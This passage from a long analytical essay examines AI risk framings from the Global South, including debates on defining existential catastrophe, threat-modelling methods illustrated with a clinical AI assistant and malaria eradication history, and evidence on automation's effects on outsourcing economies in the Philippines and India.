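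Mainstream researchers have largely accepted that catastrophe can be slow. Chin includes gradual loss of control and environmental risk among six catastrophic risks from AI, and Grey and Segerie discuss accumulative risks such as the concentration of power and people's growing dependence on machines. Singh and Vale complained in 2021 that people imagined existential risk as a series of "one-hit knock-outs", a description that was more accurate then than it is now.

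But Singh and Vale go beyond accumulative risk. Kasirzadeh changes the speed of the disaster but not its scope, because humanity's future still collapses in the end. Singh and Vale also change the scope, so that a disaster for a Southern population can be existential even if the rest of the world prospers. Orembo lowers the required severity too. The harms she calls existential, because of their "slow violence" (damage that builds up without any single dramatic event), include an identity programme that citizens can't refuse. Someone could accept the change in speed but reject the changes in scope and severity.

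### What the standard definition protects

The standard definition of existential risk, from the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, concerns the potential of humanity as a whole. Even the complete ruin of one country does not count unless it leads to a much larger loss.

Singh and Vale object to the idea of potential itself. They read Bostrom as measuring the loss by humanity's failure to reach technological maturity, which they associate with colonising other planets. They see in this the same drive to accumulate that impoverished the South. But potential can be understood differently. Grey and Segerie include moral and cultural heights in it, and a future without poverty would be one such height.

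Singh and Vale's better argument uses one of Bostrom's own categories of existential risk, in which humanity reaches technological maturity but in a dismally and irremediably flawed form. They propose that a world that avoided hostile superintelligence but suffered ecological collapse and widespread misery among vulnerable populations would qualify. It would if the misery were permanent and shaped the whole future, but they would need to show that AI makes such an outcome likely and that later generations could not undo it. Toxic waste sites and lost call-centre jobs are evidence of injustice today, but people have reversed comparable injustices before.

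The main reason to define "catastrophe" narrowly is that some losses are permanent. Humanity could not recover from an existential catastrophe, but if a credit-scoring system excludes market traders, a regulator can study it, order changes, compensate the traders and give them a right of appeal. If one word covers both, readers may misjudge which losses can be repaired. Estimates of existential risk would also become impossible to compare, since one expert's 5% might refer to extinction and another's to unemployment in Manila.

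A people can be destroyed while humanity continues, and the loss of its members and language is as final as extinction. Even Ireri and colleagues, who are cautious in most respects, call a $200 billion loss an existential crisis for Kenya. Bostrom's classification, as Grey and Segerie reproduce it, can describe this kind of harm. It sorts risks by scope, from a single person to all future generations, and separately by severity, from barely noticeable to crushing. The ruin of São Tomé and Príncipe would be local in scope and crushing in severity. Critics could use that description to demand action without claiming that the event would end humanity's prospects. They may prefer the word "existential" because it has more force in a speech.

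### The critics disagree with each other

The conditions that Ireri and colleagues set would exclude most of what Singh and Vale describe, although all of them object to the neglect of the South. Autonomous weapons kill suddenly enough, but those used in Libya did not run on frontier models, and an army without them would have had other ways to attack a retreating convoy. Electronic waste fails both conditions, because it accumulates over decades and would exist without AI.

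The loss of call-centre work comes closest to counting as a catastrophe. Frontier models now converse well enough to be a plausible cause of the losses, and the damage might exceed 5% of GDP in a country that depends heavily on outsourcing. But the loss would not be sudden if the jobs disappeared over ten years. Orembo's examples would also be too gradual to count, except perhaps a translation error that poisoned many patients at once.

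Ireri and colleagues leave slow harms to other researchers because the methods differ, and don't claim that these harms matter less. This division of labour would be fair if the other researchers had comparable money and access to models. Safety institutes and companies prioritise what they classify as severe, so a harm left out of the definition may receive less attention. Orembo would rather change what the institutes study. A government that wanted to follow "the Southern view" would have to choose between these positions, since the first leads to tests for sudden, AI-driven disasters and the second to oversight of welfare, credit and identity systems.

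### Does fear of extinction distract from present harm?

Singh and Vale end with an accusation, shared by many critics, that distant AI apocalypses draw attention away from the dangers Southern populations face now. They argue both that stories about superintelligence may capture the public's imagination and that a research agenda set mostly in the North may use up limited funding.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe draw public attention away from the technology's immediate harms. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, and then said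 how much different risks concerned them. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them more.

This is good evidence against the simple claim that people have a fixed amount of worry and that worrying about extinction leaves less for other harms. It is weaker evidence about politics. Reading a few headlines is different from seeing years of news coverage, and a survey respondent can be very worried about everything without having to choose, as a minister with one bill to put before parliament or a foundation with a fixed budget must. The participants also lived in two rich countries, so the results may not hold in Kenya or the Philippines, where people face different harms and see different news.

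The claim about funding is harder to test. Silva found that only 1.3% of safety papers at leading conferences were mainly about catastrophic dangers, which suggests that such research is a small part of the academic field, although companies and institutes do much of their work outside those conferences. Donors who give money to prevent extinction might also otherwise have given it to pandemic preparedness or to nothing at all, in which case clinics in Rwanda would be no better off.

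In at least one case, concern about catastrophe may have helped. The British government, which hosted the first AI Safety Summit, also helps fund the African hub in Cape Town, and British and Canadian money supported one author's contribution to the paper by Ireri and colleagues. One example can't show what happens overall. A proper test would follow funders and legislatures that deal with both kinds of risk and check whether their spending or lawmaking on present harms fell as their work on extinction grew.

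## How does the place where AI is used change a threat model?

A threshold sets how large a loss must be, but evaluators still have to work out how that loss could happen, which depends partly on where people use the system. Of the three parts of a threat model, the hazard depends mostly on the software, while the vulnerability and the exposure depend on the place. If a developer supplies the same AI medical assistant to clinics in Boston and Kigali, it will make much the same mistakes when people ask it the same questions in the same language. But a pharmacist in Boston may catch a wrong dose that would go unnoticed in a Rwandan clinic with a single nurse.

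Ireri and colleagues take this way of describing risk from *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, the 2018 paper that Singh and Vale also drew on. To show how the parts combine, they use the example of the 1955–1969 malaria eradication campaign. Its planners prescribed one method for very different places and got very different results.

### One method against malaria

The World Health Organization (WHO) launched its malaria eradication campaign in 1955. Its main tool was DDT, an insecticide that workers had to spray on the inside walls of houses only once or twice a year. According to Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso (2011), in *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)*, the planners assumed they already had all the knowledge they needed. They tried to prevent local changes to the plan and abandoned older measures such as destroying the marshes where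 mosquitoes bred. International money went only to countries that accepted the goal and the method.

Countries that had a working health infrastructure, or could build one, often eliminated malaria. Elsewhere, mosquitoes became resistant to DDT or avoided walls sprayed with it, and malaria returned to some areas after years of absence. In 1969 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, accepted that some countries could not eradicate malaria soon and should aim to control it instead.

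Ireri and colleagues argue that the hazard was the same everywhere, but vulnerability and exposure differed. Health services in Africa were weak and had to treat existing patients while money went to eradication, and malaria affected large areas. In their view, the planners paid too much attention to the hazard and too little to vulnerability and exposure.

The malaria eradication programme left out much of sub-Saharan Africa from the start, according to *The Global Health System*. *Short History of Malaria and Its Eradication in Italy* reports that only three African countries had partial campaigns, because pilot projects had suggested that the method would not work in the rest of the continent. Most of Africa therefore never had a full campaign. Health officials tried the method locally, found that it didn't work well enough and did not extend it, which is close to what Ireri and colleagues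 want evaluators to do with AI. But the officials had little to offer instead. *Global malaria eradication and the importance of Plasmodium falciparum epidemiology in Africa* reports that the African effort ended in the early 1960s and that a new global strategy centred on Africa was launched in 2000. Local testing can keep an unsuitable tool out of use, but someone still has to develop a replacement.

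The hazard itself also varied somewhat from place to place. *Global Fight against Malaria* explains that DDT worked best where malaria came in seasonal peaks and less well where transmission was high all year. Even an excellent health service would therefore have had a harder task in the worst-affected regions. Similarly, an AI model that makes more errors in Kinyarwanda than in English is a greater hazard in Rwanda, however good the clinics are.

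Even where the early African projects could not stop new infections, illness and deaths fell to very low levels as long as everyone was covered, then rose again soon after the projects ended. A tool can therefore save lives even if it misses its official target, and a donor who withdraws it can do harm. A threat model for AI in a clinic should include what happens when the grant runs out, especially if staff have stopped practising the skills that the tool replaced.

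The malaria campaign also shows the risk of relying on pass marks. Its managers wanted exact rules for when to stop mass spraying, and WHO's experts gave them figures, such as fewer than 0.5 infections a year per 1,000 people. The experts insisted that local experience should guide the decision, but the managers quickly began to treat the figures as thresholds for moving to the next phase. In Sri Lanka, which malaria specialists had considered a model country, the monitoring system failed to react to four years of clear deterioration, and an epidemic followed in 1968 and 1969. A developer who stopped monitoring an AI medical assistant once it had passed its safety evaluation would run a similar risk.

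WHO's later campaign against smallpox succeeded. Its planners had studied the malaria programme's failure and set out principles and example methods instead of directives, so that each country could fit the work into its own health service. Countries can therefore pursue a single global goal with different methods.

### Why a safe result may not travel

Ireri and colleagues take the term "portability trap" from a 2019 paper by Andrew Selbst and others on fairness in machine learning. That paper also describes a "framing trap". Evaluators fall into the framing trap when they test a model's outputs but leave out the people, equipment and institutions around it. They may then not notice that a safe result depended on those surroundings.

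Suppose a test question describes a woman with signs of a dangerous pregnancy complication, and the model's answer is that she should go to the nearest emergency department. An American doctor would mark the answer as safe. But if she lives a day's travel from a hospital, it leaves out what she most needs to know, which is what to do until she gets there. This can happen even if the model's medical knowledge is perfect, and more questions of the same kind would not reveal the problem, because the graders would also assume that a hospital is nearby.

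One objection is that African doctors have always learned from research done elsewhere. Ireri and colleagues reply that clinicians adjust to local conditions through practice, whereas an AI system may not adjust reliably unless someone trains and tests it for those conditions. This reply is only partly convincing, because the nurse who uses the assistant can still adapt its advice, and a developer can give it the national treatment guidelines. Evaluators can check whether these measures are enough.

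Orembo argues more broadly that safety rules assume working courts, data protection authorities with real powers, reliable electricity and connections, formal jobs that generate records, and a press and civil society strong enough to expose failures. Where these exist, she writes, "the surrounding institutions convert disclosure into consequences". Her distinction between model risk and deployment risk fits the three-part account fairly well, since model risk is mostly about hazard and deployment risk is mostly about vulnerability and exposure.

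Suppose a company discloses that its medical assistant makes more mistakes with young children. In a country with strong institutions, a journalist might report it, a regulator might order a warning, and a family with medical records might sue. If there is no health reporter, the regulator lacks legal powers, and the clinic keeps no records, even a completely honest disclosure can change nothing.

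This mechanism is plausible, but Orembo doesn't measure how often disclosure leads to consequences in any country, and she allows that institutions in the North are imperfect too. Southern countries also have institutions of their own. Kenya's Communications Authority, for example, runs a regulatory sandbox, a scheme for supervising new AI applications. Orembo stresses that Africa's 54 countries differ enormously in what their institutions can do, so a threat model for Kenya has to start from Kenyan courts and regulators rather than an average for the continent.

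Place also affects some of the dangers that Orembo classes as model risk. Ireri and colleagues point out that adversaries can more easily obtain and use dangerous capabilities where the state is weak. Someone who wanted AI help to make a pathogen could work in the country with the least oversight, and the disease could then spread to countries with strict oversight. This gives even researchers who care only about worldwide catastrophe a reason to study weak institutions.

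### How solid are the infrastructure figures?

The claim that only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity comes from the World Resources Institute, a research organisation that Ireri and colleagues cite. Other estimates are close. NDTV (2023) quoted a report by WHO, the World Bank and two energy organisations that found power unreliable in half the region's facilities. WHO's *Electricity in health-care facilities* adds that about 15% have no electricity at all. SEforALL's *World Health Day 2026* (2026) puts the number without adequate power at about 100,000. That is about 60% of the 166,720 facilities in the total Nairametrics took from the 2023 report, which leaves 40% with adequate power.

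Some sources give a lower figure of 28%, including IRENA and SELCO Foundation's *Electrification with renewables* (2025). Health Policy Watch describes a 2013 study of 11 countries that found the same share, so the 2025 figure may come from older data.

The staffing figure needs more updating. Ahmat, Okoroafor and colleagues (2022), in *The health workforce status in the WHO African Region*, surveyed 47 countries and found 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people in 2018, against WHO's threshold of 4.45. For 2022, Asamani, Bediakon and colleagues (2024), in *State of the health workforce in the WHO African Region*, found about 2.7 per 1,000, including dentists and pharmacists. Those two professions make up less than a tenth of the total, judging by the numbers for each profession in *Projected health workforce requirements and shortage for addressing the disease burden*, so a comparable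 figure would be roughly 2.5. Some of the apparent growth may reflect better records.

Even 2.5 is little more than half of WHO's threshold, which may itself be too low. *Estimating the threshold of health workforce densities towards universal health coverage* calculates that the region needs about 6.6 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people to reach 70% on an index of health coverage.

The average also covers a hundredfold range. In 2022, by the broader count, Niger had about 0.24 of these health workers per 1,000 people, South Africa had 7.8 and Seychelles had 24. Asamani and colleagues also estimate, from studies in ten countries, that 27% of the region's skilled health workers are unemployed. So some clinics have nobody to check an AI tool's advice because nobody funds the post, even though trained nurses live nearby. A ministry considering such a tool could compare its cost with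 the cost of hiring those nurses.

Failures in one service can also spread to others. Ireri and colleagues distinguish infrastructure that is critical in itself, such as emergency care, from infrastructure that is critical because other services depend on it. Electricity is both. When it fails, a clinic may lose its lights, medical equipment and connection to an AI assistant at once.

### An illustrative calculation

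None of these figures shows how many dangerous answers would reach patients. To estimate that, an evaluator needs to multiply three numbers, one for each part of the threat model: how often the system gives dangerous advice (the hazard), what share of that advice the staff miss (the vulnerability), and how many consultations take place (the exposure).

Suppose a clinical assistant gives dangerous advice in 0.5% of consultations, wherever people use it. The table uses invented numbers to show how the parts interact.

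| Setting | Consultations | Dangerous answers | Share that staff catch | Answers that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong clinics, heavy use | 200,000 | 1,000 | 90% | 100 |
| Weak clinics, heavy use | 200,000 | 1,000 | 40% | 600 |
| Weak clinics, light use | 20,000 | 100 | 40% | 60 |

With equal use, weak clinics let through six times as many errors as strong clinics. With a tenth of the use, they let through fewer in total, although each patient still faces six times the risk. Researchers would have to measure whether weak institutions or low use has the larger effect on the total. In this example, the totals would be equal if the weak clinics handled about 33,000 consultations, so a successful programme to expand access could give their country the higher total within a few years.

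The result also depends on the error rate being the same everywhere. If the assistant made twice as many dangerous errors in the local language, 120 would get through in the lightly used clinics, more than in the strong ones. Most bad advice does not kill, so even the 600 errors would probably fall short of Ireri and colleagues' threshold for a severe risk, but the same arithmetic applies to everyday harm.

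A health ministry would also want to know how often unaided staff make dangerous mistakes. If overworked nurses gave dangerous advice in 2% of consultations without the assistant, that would be 4,000 errors in 200,000 consultations, and 600 with the assistant would be a great improvement.

### Methods for building a threat model

Invented numbers can show how the parts of a threat model fit together, but using the model in practice requires real ones, and before looking for them someone has to think of the ways a system could fail. Modern threat modelling took shape during the Second World War, when American and British planners tried to anticipate what the Axis powers would do. It still centres on what an intelligent and determined adversary would do. This is useful for anticipating hacking but less useful for power cuts, which can happen without an adversary. Ireri and colleagues review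 methods that together cover both.

In **reference class forecasting**, the analyst chooses a group of similar past events, finds out how they usually ended, and adjusts for whatever is new about AI. This counters the habit of expecting one's own project to go better than earlier ones did, and it can require little more than public records. It works badly when records are scarce or no past events are similar enough.

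For Africa, Ireri and colleagues suggest studying episodes of mass violence in which technology spread inflammatory material faster than institutions could respond, as well as chains of infrastructure failures that killed many people. An analyst who collects only cases that ended in mass death can't estimate how likely that outcome is. The analyst also needs to include elections in which rumours spread by phone and nobody died, and blackouts that hospitals got through.

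**Structured expert elicitation** is for questions with little historical data. The organisers ask experts for probabilities and for how uncertain they are about them. They also ask test questions with known answers, and give more weight to experts who did well on them. This turns vague worries into numbers that others can compare, but the numbers depend on who counts as an expert.

Ireri and colleagues propose splitting the work, citing Koessler and Schuett's *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023). AI specialists, who may live anywhere, would estimate what models will be able to do. African public health officials, biosecurity specialists and conflict analysts would estimate the consequences in their own countries. For the clinical assistant, an engineer could estimate the 0.5% error rate, and a Rwandan district nurse could estimate that staff would catch 40% of the errors. The two estimates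 can depend on each other, which is a weakness of this approach. Staff catch crude mistakes more easily than plausible ones, so the nurse would need to see examples of the errors before estimating how many her colleagues would notice.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assessed AI risks without specifying where AI is used. It surveyed 272 experts in a Delphi study, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds and can revise its views. On current trends, the experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years from 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They judged AI users and people affected by AI the most vulnerable, and information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors.

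If the 18 risks were independent, these estimates would imply about an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years. The risks certainly overlap, which lowers that figure, and a $100 billion loss is much easier to reach than a million deaths. Still, the result suggests that experts who judge risks one at a time may not check the combined probability their answers imply. Even if accurate, worldwide estimates for whole sectors would not help a ministry in Kigali decide how much supervision a clinical assistant needs.

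In **scenario planning**, participants describe several plausible futures, rather than predicting one, and ask whether a proposed response would work in each. A ministry might imagine that the developer doubles the assistant's price, that a storm cuts the connection for two weeks, or that the tool works so well that clinics stop hiring. The method is inexpensive, copes with uncertainty and involves local communities directly. However, it produces stories rather than probabilities. Ireri and colleagues also note that it handles gradual decline poorly, which is a serious gap if slow harm is the main concern.

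**System-theoretic process analysis** (STPA) treats an accident as a loss of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed. The analyst decides which losses to prevent, identifies the conditions that would lead to them, and maps who or what controls each part of the system. The analyst then looks for instructions that would be unsafe and asks why someone or something might give them. STPA finds dangers that arise from interactions between components, and it covers managers and regulators as well as machines. But it takes a lot of work, and an analyst who misunderstands how the clinic runs will get the map wrong.

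**Hybrid threat modelling** combines several techniques and pays particular attention to local culture and to feedback loops, such as an attack that provokes a reprisal, which provokes another attack. Its breadth is appealing, but it is the least clearly specified of the five. Ireri and colleagues do not set out its steps, and the source they cite is a guide from a security training company, so two teams could claim to use it and do different things.

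They then match the methods to five conditions that are common in Africa:

| Local condition | Main method | How to adapt it |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce money | Reference class forecasting and scenario planning | Start with quick assessments and study further only the risks that could be severe |
| Poor connectivity | Scenario planning | Trace how AI reaches people who are offline, such as through radio or text messages |
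| Few technical experts | Structured expert elicitation | Combine remote AI specialists with local specialists in health, infrastructure and government |
| Weak state capacity | STPA | Include the state's power to enforce rules, and allow for the chance that it will not act |
| Armed conflict | Hybrid threat modelling | Include group grievances, outside support for armed groups and trust in the security forces |

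As the row on connectivity shows, people who never open a chatbot can still be exposed to AI risks. The calculation above could lead readers to overlook this exposure, and a count of users would miss it. For example, a radio presenter may read out a false story that a model wrote, or a foreign agency may use AI to decide which villages receive aid.

The scheme is less helpful where conditions overlap, as they usually do. A country at war is likely to have a weak state, little money and few AI specialists, so it would qualify for every method in the table. The conflict is sharpest for STPA, which is labour-intensive but which Ireri and colleagues recommend for places where the state can do least. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) offers a partial solution. It advises AI companies to start with one or two people and a single threat model, record the resources used,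 and extend the work only if it uncovers new and serious ways to fail. Later analyses can often reuse parts of the first. A university team or a ministry could take the same approach.

Companies could also include local knowledge in work they already do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a developer that invites outside experts to workshops on how its models might cause a catastrophe, and recommends that such experts also review the finished threat models. Including an East African clinician or grid engineer in both the workshops and the reviews would take little extra effort.

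### When the power or the connection fails

Another illustrative example shows how STPA works. In it, an assistant runs on a distant server and advises a nurse through a tablet.

The loss to prevent is a patient's death or serious injury, which could happen if the patient gets the wrong treatment or gets the right one too late. The nurse controls the treatment, and the assistant influences the nurse. A doctor at the district hospital can overrule both by phone. The developer controls the assistant through updates, which depend on records the tablet sends back. If the health ministry hears of problems, it can suspend the assistant.

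The analyst then asks what happens if the connection drops during a consultation. STPA looks for four kinds of unsafe control:

- **A necessary instruction never arrives.** The assistant would have warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but the warning doesn't load. The nurse takes the silence as a sign that nothing is wrong.
- **An instruction arrives that is unsafe.** The tablet switches to a smaller model stored on the device, which makes more mistakes, and nothing on the screen indicates the change.
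- **An instruction comes at the wrong time.** The advice appears when the connection returns, by which time the nurse is seeing another patient.
- **An instruction stops too soon.** The screen shows the first dose of a drug but not the line that gives the daily maximum.

All of these cases can occur even when the model's answers are correct, so testing those answers would not reveal the problem. Each case suggests a remedy. The tablet could display a complete answer or none, show clearly when it is offline, and label each piece of advice with the patient's name and an expiry time. The clinic could keep a printed list of danger signs and practise using it.

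Outages can also make monitoring misleading. If the tablet can't send its records during an outage and doesn't store them, the developer sees only the consultations that went smoothly. The worst clinics would look safe because records of their failures never reached the server. Saving the records on the tablet and sending them later would solve this, provided the battery lasts.

An outage can also take away several defences at once. In the earlier example of weak clinics with heavy use, 600 errors got through. That total would rise to 720 if outages affected a tenth of consultations, dangerous advice were twice as common during them, and staff who couldn't phone the hospital caught only 10% of it. A quarter of the 720 errors would occur during outages. An evaluator who tested the error rate and the staff's vigilance separately, on a day with good power, would miss the extra 120.

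Ireri and colleagues conclude that systems for such settings should fail safely without depending on constant human supervision. The assistant could, for example, stop giving doses when it can't confirm the patient's weight. But a tool that shuts down whenever conditions are poor would be least available in the places that need it most. A ministry could test how well different designs balance safety and availability by cutting the connection at random points in practice consultations and comparing how nurses manage with each design.

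### How far to trust the framework

Ireri and colleagues call their framework a starting point and report no evaluation that has used it. The nearest completed work they cite is a 2020 case study by Kaberuka and Johnson, who adapted a version of STPA for computer security to Rwandan health care. The study suggests that analysts can use the method in such a setting, but it doesn't test the rest of the framework or how it matches methods to conditions. Ireri and colleagues also acknowledge that they concentrate on existing dangers that AI could make worse and have no procedure for finding new ones.

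Some of the weaknesses are common to the whole field. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes most work on catastrophic AI risk as still qualitative, with disagreement over how a disaster would unfold and what numbers to put on it. This makes the work hard to use for setting thresholds or choosing between safeguards. It would be unfair to hold a proposal from Nairobi and Cape Town to a standard that better-funded groups don't meet, but a ministry shouldn't treat the proposal's output as a measurement.

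To test the framework, two teams could study the same clinical assistant before its launch, one using the framework and the other a standard company checklist, with each listing the failures it expected. After a year, an independent group could compare the lists with what had gone wrong. If the first team predicted more of the serious failures at a reasonable cost, others would have reason to adopt the framework. If both lists were equally good, knowledge of the clinic may matter more than the choice of framework.

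### Poor regions of rich countries

Ireri and colleagues say the problem they describe probably extends beyond Africa to any region that evaluators have left out, though Africa stands out for its scale. A village clinic in the United States with one nurse, a bad connection and the nearest hospital hours away may have more in common with a rural Rwandan clinic than with a hospital in Boston. A well-equipped private hospital in Nairobi may be more like the one in Boston. Staffing also varies within Africa, and in WHO's figures the gap between Niger and South Africa is far larger than the gap between the African average and the threshold.

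Developers have reason to describe test settings by their conditions rather than by continent. One profile, such as "one nurse, power for half the day, no specialist within reach", could be used for clinics in several countries, which would make the tests cheaper per country. Where the profile also fits clinics in rich countries, voters and legislators there would have an interest in the tests.

Power, staffing and distance vary from one district to the next, but courts, regulators and national newspapers usually serve a whole country. A poor county in a rich country can therefore share Rwanda's local conditions and still have a national regulator that can recall a faulty product and a helicopter that can take a patient to a city hospital. A company that tested its assistant in rural Montana could learn how nurses cope when the screen goes blank, but not whether a Rwandan patient harmed by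 the same fault could get the company to fix it.

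## Which severe risks do researchers from the Global South put forward?

Abungu and colleagues set out six severe risks in 2024. One is economic decline, where technology from abroad ruins a country's main industry and nobody has to compensate the country. The others are deadlier wars, lasting dictatorship, mass manipulation, the subordination of Southern cultures, and AI that escapes human control and kills very many people, perhaps everyone.

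Their paper is about future systems that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people, which they expected within five to ten years. They think existing AI could already cause some version of these harms. Researchers can therefore use today's evidence to test the early steps of each pathway but not its end.

### Economic decline

Many poor countries grew richer by selling cheap labour, first in factories and later in call centres and software firms. Abungu and colleagues expect AI to erode that advantage in two stages. First, software becomes able to do office work, so a bank in Ohio can bring home and automate the customer calls it now sends to Manila. Then capable robots make the same possible for factory work, and poor countries lose industries too. Most of the profit goes to the countries that develop the models.

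Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that a country could end up worse off even if all its people kept their jobs. Its terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to its imports, would fall, so its exports would buy fewer imports.

In their simplest model, a developing country has only unskilled labour. Rich countries combine the goods it makes with capital, which here includes skills as well as machines, to produce everything people consume. World output is Y = Kᵅ L¹⁻ᵅ, where K is capital, L is labour and α is capital's share of income. Each unit of labour earns (1 − α)Y/L, which is also the country's terms of trade because labour is all it has to sell.

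Automation raises α. Output then grows, which tends to raise what labour earns, but labour gets a smaller share of that output. For a small rise in α, labour loses overall if the world's ratio of capital to labour is below e^(1/(1 − α)). The table shows what happens when α rises from 0.4 to 0.5. The ratios are in the model's own units, so they don't correspond to any count of machines.

| Capital per unit of labour | World output | Income of a country with only labour |
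|---|---|---|
| 3 | Up 12% | Down 7% |
| 8 | Up 23% | Up 3% |

When capital is very plentiful, labour is scarce enough to share in the gains. Otherwise the labour-exporting country gets poorer even as the world gets richer. A country that owns some capital gains on that part of its income. In the first row, only countries with less than about a quarter of the world's average capital per worker would lose. Korinek and Stiglitz think China has changed enough to be among the winners. Oil exporters could lose in a similar way if AI helps the world use less oil.

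Within one country, a government can tax the winners and compensate the losers. No institution can do this between countries, so Korinek and Stiglitz think the danger is greater for the South.

Korinek and Stiglitz also raise the main objection to their own argument. If automation makes capital more profitable, investors build more of it, which raises wages. In a model with only capital and labour and a stable long-run return on capital, workers end up better off. Korinek and Stiglitz reply that land and natural resources are limited, so the owners of these resources may take the gains instead. They also allow that AI could make workers more valuable, as microscopes did. Their theory shows that a poor country could lose, but whether it does depends on quantities that nobody can yet measure well.

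### What has happened to outsourced work

The Philippines and India are good places to look for these effects. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* reports that outsourcing accounts for nearly 2 million jobs and more than 8% of GDP in the Philippines, and nearly 6 million jobs and about 7% of GDP in India.

Contact centre exports from the Philippines are still growing, which suggests that foreign clients are not moving work back to their own countries on a large scale. The centres employed 1.68 million people in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and their revenue rose 7% to $33.9 billion, according to industry figures in Daily Tribune's *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (2026). The industry has an interest in reporting growth, but The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) also reports that employment was still growing in November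 2026.

Job growth is slowing, though. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) describes export revenue that keeps rising while fewer new jobs appear. The wider outsourcing industry expects its workforce to grow 2.6% in 2026, but it would need almost 10% a year to reach its target of 2.5 million workers by 2028.

India's five largest IT companies had 6,981 fewer employees in March 2026 than a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *How to embrace AI*. Business Standard's *Top 5 IT cos' net hiring down for FY26; uncertainties to continue* reports that Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) lost 23,460 employees that year, including more than 12,000 whom it laid off as part of a plan to adapt to AI and other new technology. The five companies then added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, but analysts quoted in Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27,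 but demand remains weak* (2026) doubt that this is a recovery.

Headcounts can't separate the effect of AI from other influences on these companies, such as war in West Asia, American visa policy and cautious clients. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) uses a better test, comparing 4,509 firms with staff in India before and after they turned to AI. Four quarters after a firm reviewed a contract for an AI coding assistant, its technical hiring was about 6% lower in India and 3% lower in its home country. But the estimate for India is too imprecise to support or rule out a large shift of work away from the country, since it is consistent with anything from a fall of a third to a rise of a third.

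The evidence on prices, which matter most for the terms of trade, is more direct. Reuters' *AI Reshapes India's IT Services Sector Contracts* (2026) reports that clients are demanding steep price cuts and that companies increasingly tie their fees to results instead of hours worked. This is roughly what Korinek and Stiglitz's mechanism would look like in a single contract. However, *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) found that the big companies mostly kept or improved their profit margins between July and September, with TCS's margin staying at 24%.

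Stable margins suggest that the companies cut costs about as fast as prices fell. They don't show that India is unharmed, because wages are a large part of those costs. In Philippine contact centres, revenue per worker rose about 3% in 2025, but the price of a call may still have fallen if each agent now handles more calls with AI's help. Trade statistics that recorded prices per task would show whether prices fell.

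The clearest losses so far are in hiring. The World Bank (2025) found that South Asian job listings in the occupations AI could most easily take over fell by about 20% relative to other occupations. The fall began after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when rising interest rates were also hurting technology companies, so AI may not explain all of it. In a later presentation, the World Bank (2026) reports that as South Asia's outsourcing industry rapidly adopted AI, its exports surged but younger, fairly skilled workers lost jobs.

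Sources disagree about who is most at risk. The World Bank points to people at the start of their careers. In India, however, recent graduates made up 60–65% of the five companies' net additions, and the head of one staffing firm says layoffs are concentrated among people with five to twelve years' experience in routine work such as software maintenance and manual testing. In *AI and Services-Led Growth*, Copestake, Marczinek and colleagues used online job adverts to show that Indian employers' growing demand for AI skills since 2016 has reduced other vacancies and the wages on offer, particularly for managers and professionals. Korinek and Stiglitz's model, in which unskilled workers lose, may therefore not fit India's office workers well.

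Freelancers have less protection than employees, and company headcounts don't show when they lose clients to AI. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of Bangladeshi freelancers, cites research that found that posts on a large online platform for writing and coding jobs that AI can do fell by 21% relative to posts for manual-intensive jobs within eight months of ChatGPT's release.

Kenya is harder to judge because the figure Segun and colleagues cite, an industry association's count of almost two million digital workers, is a total and doesn't show a trend. They also report that a chatbot at MTN, an African telecoms company, has affected the number of people working in its call centres. Jobs can therefore disappear in Africa without any foreign client moving work back to its own country.

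None of this yet amounts to a national catastrophe. Bhaskar Chakravorti of Tufts University expects India to have a net loss of nearly 2 million jobs over five years and to lose $12 billion a year in wages. That would be terrible for those workers, but the lost wages equal only about 0.3% of India's GDP. The Philippines depends more on a single industry, outsourcing. If that industry lost about three-fifths of its revenue, the loss would reach 5% of GDP, the threshold Ireri and colleagues use. In Davao Today's *AI agents to wipe out call center industry*, Emmanuel Lallana of the University of the Philippines cites one firm's forecast of 300,000 net job losses in five years, about a sixth of the industry's workforce. He also warns that AI agents, which can handle complex requests with little supervision, could eliminate call-centre work entirely.

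### Deadlier wars and worse outbreaks

Abungu and colleagues think AI could make wars more likely and more destructive. A government that sends machines instead of soldiers loses fewer of its own people, so it faces less opposition at home. Weapons that aim themselves let small or poorly trained groups carry out large attacks. If both sides automate their decisions, an error could set off a series of attacks and counterattacks before anyone can intervene.

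This danger depends on how common armed conflict already is. Africa had about 31 conflicts involving a state in 2020, and more than 50 between non-state groups in 2017. Abungu and colleagues argue that armed groups in poor countries can get advanced AI weapons from others even if they lack the skills and computing power to develop them. Sudan's warring parties have allegedly received drones and other weapons from Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates. Smuggling and falling prices could spread AI weapons further.

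The argument about supply is convincing, but there is little evidence that AI has made a war in the Global South deadlier. Segun and colleagues write that deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech worsened ethnic conflict during the Tigray war in Ethiopia, which ended in November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT appeared. The titles of the two sources they cite mention hate speech on Facebook and Telegram and Facebook's algorithms, but not AI-generated content. Deepfakes existed by then, so the claim could be true, but it is safer to conclude that software for ranking posts helped spread hate speech written by people. Ranking software is a form of AI, though a much older one than the frontier models that safety institutes test.

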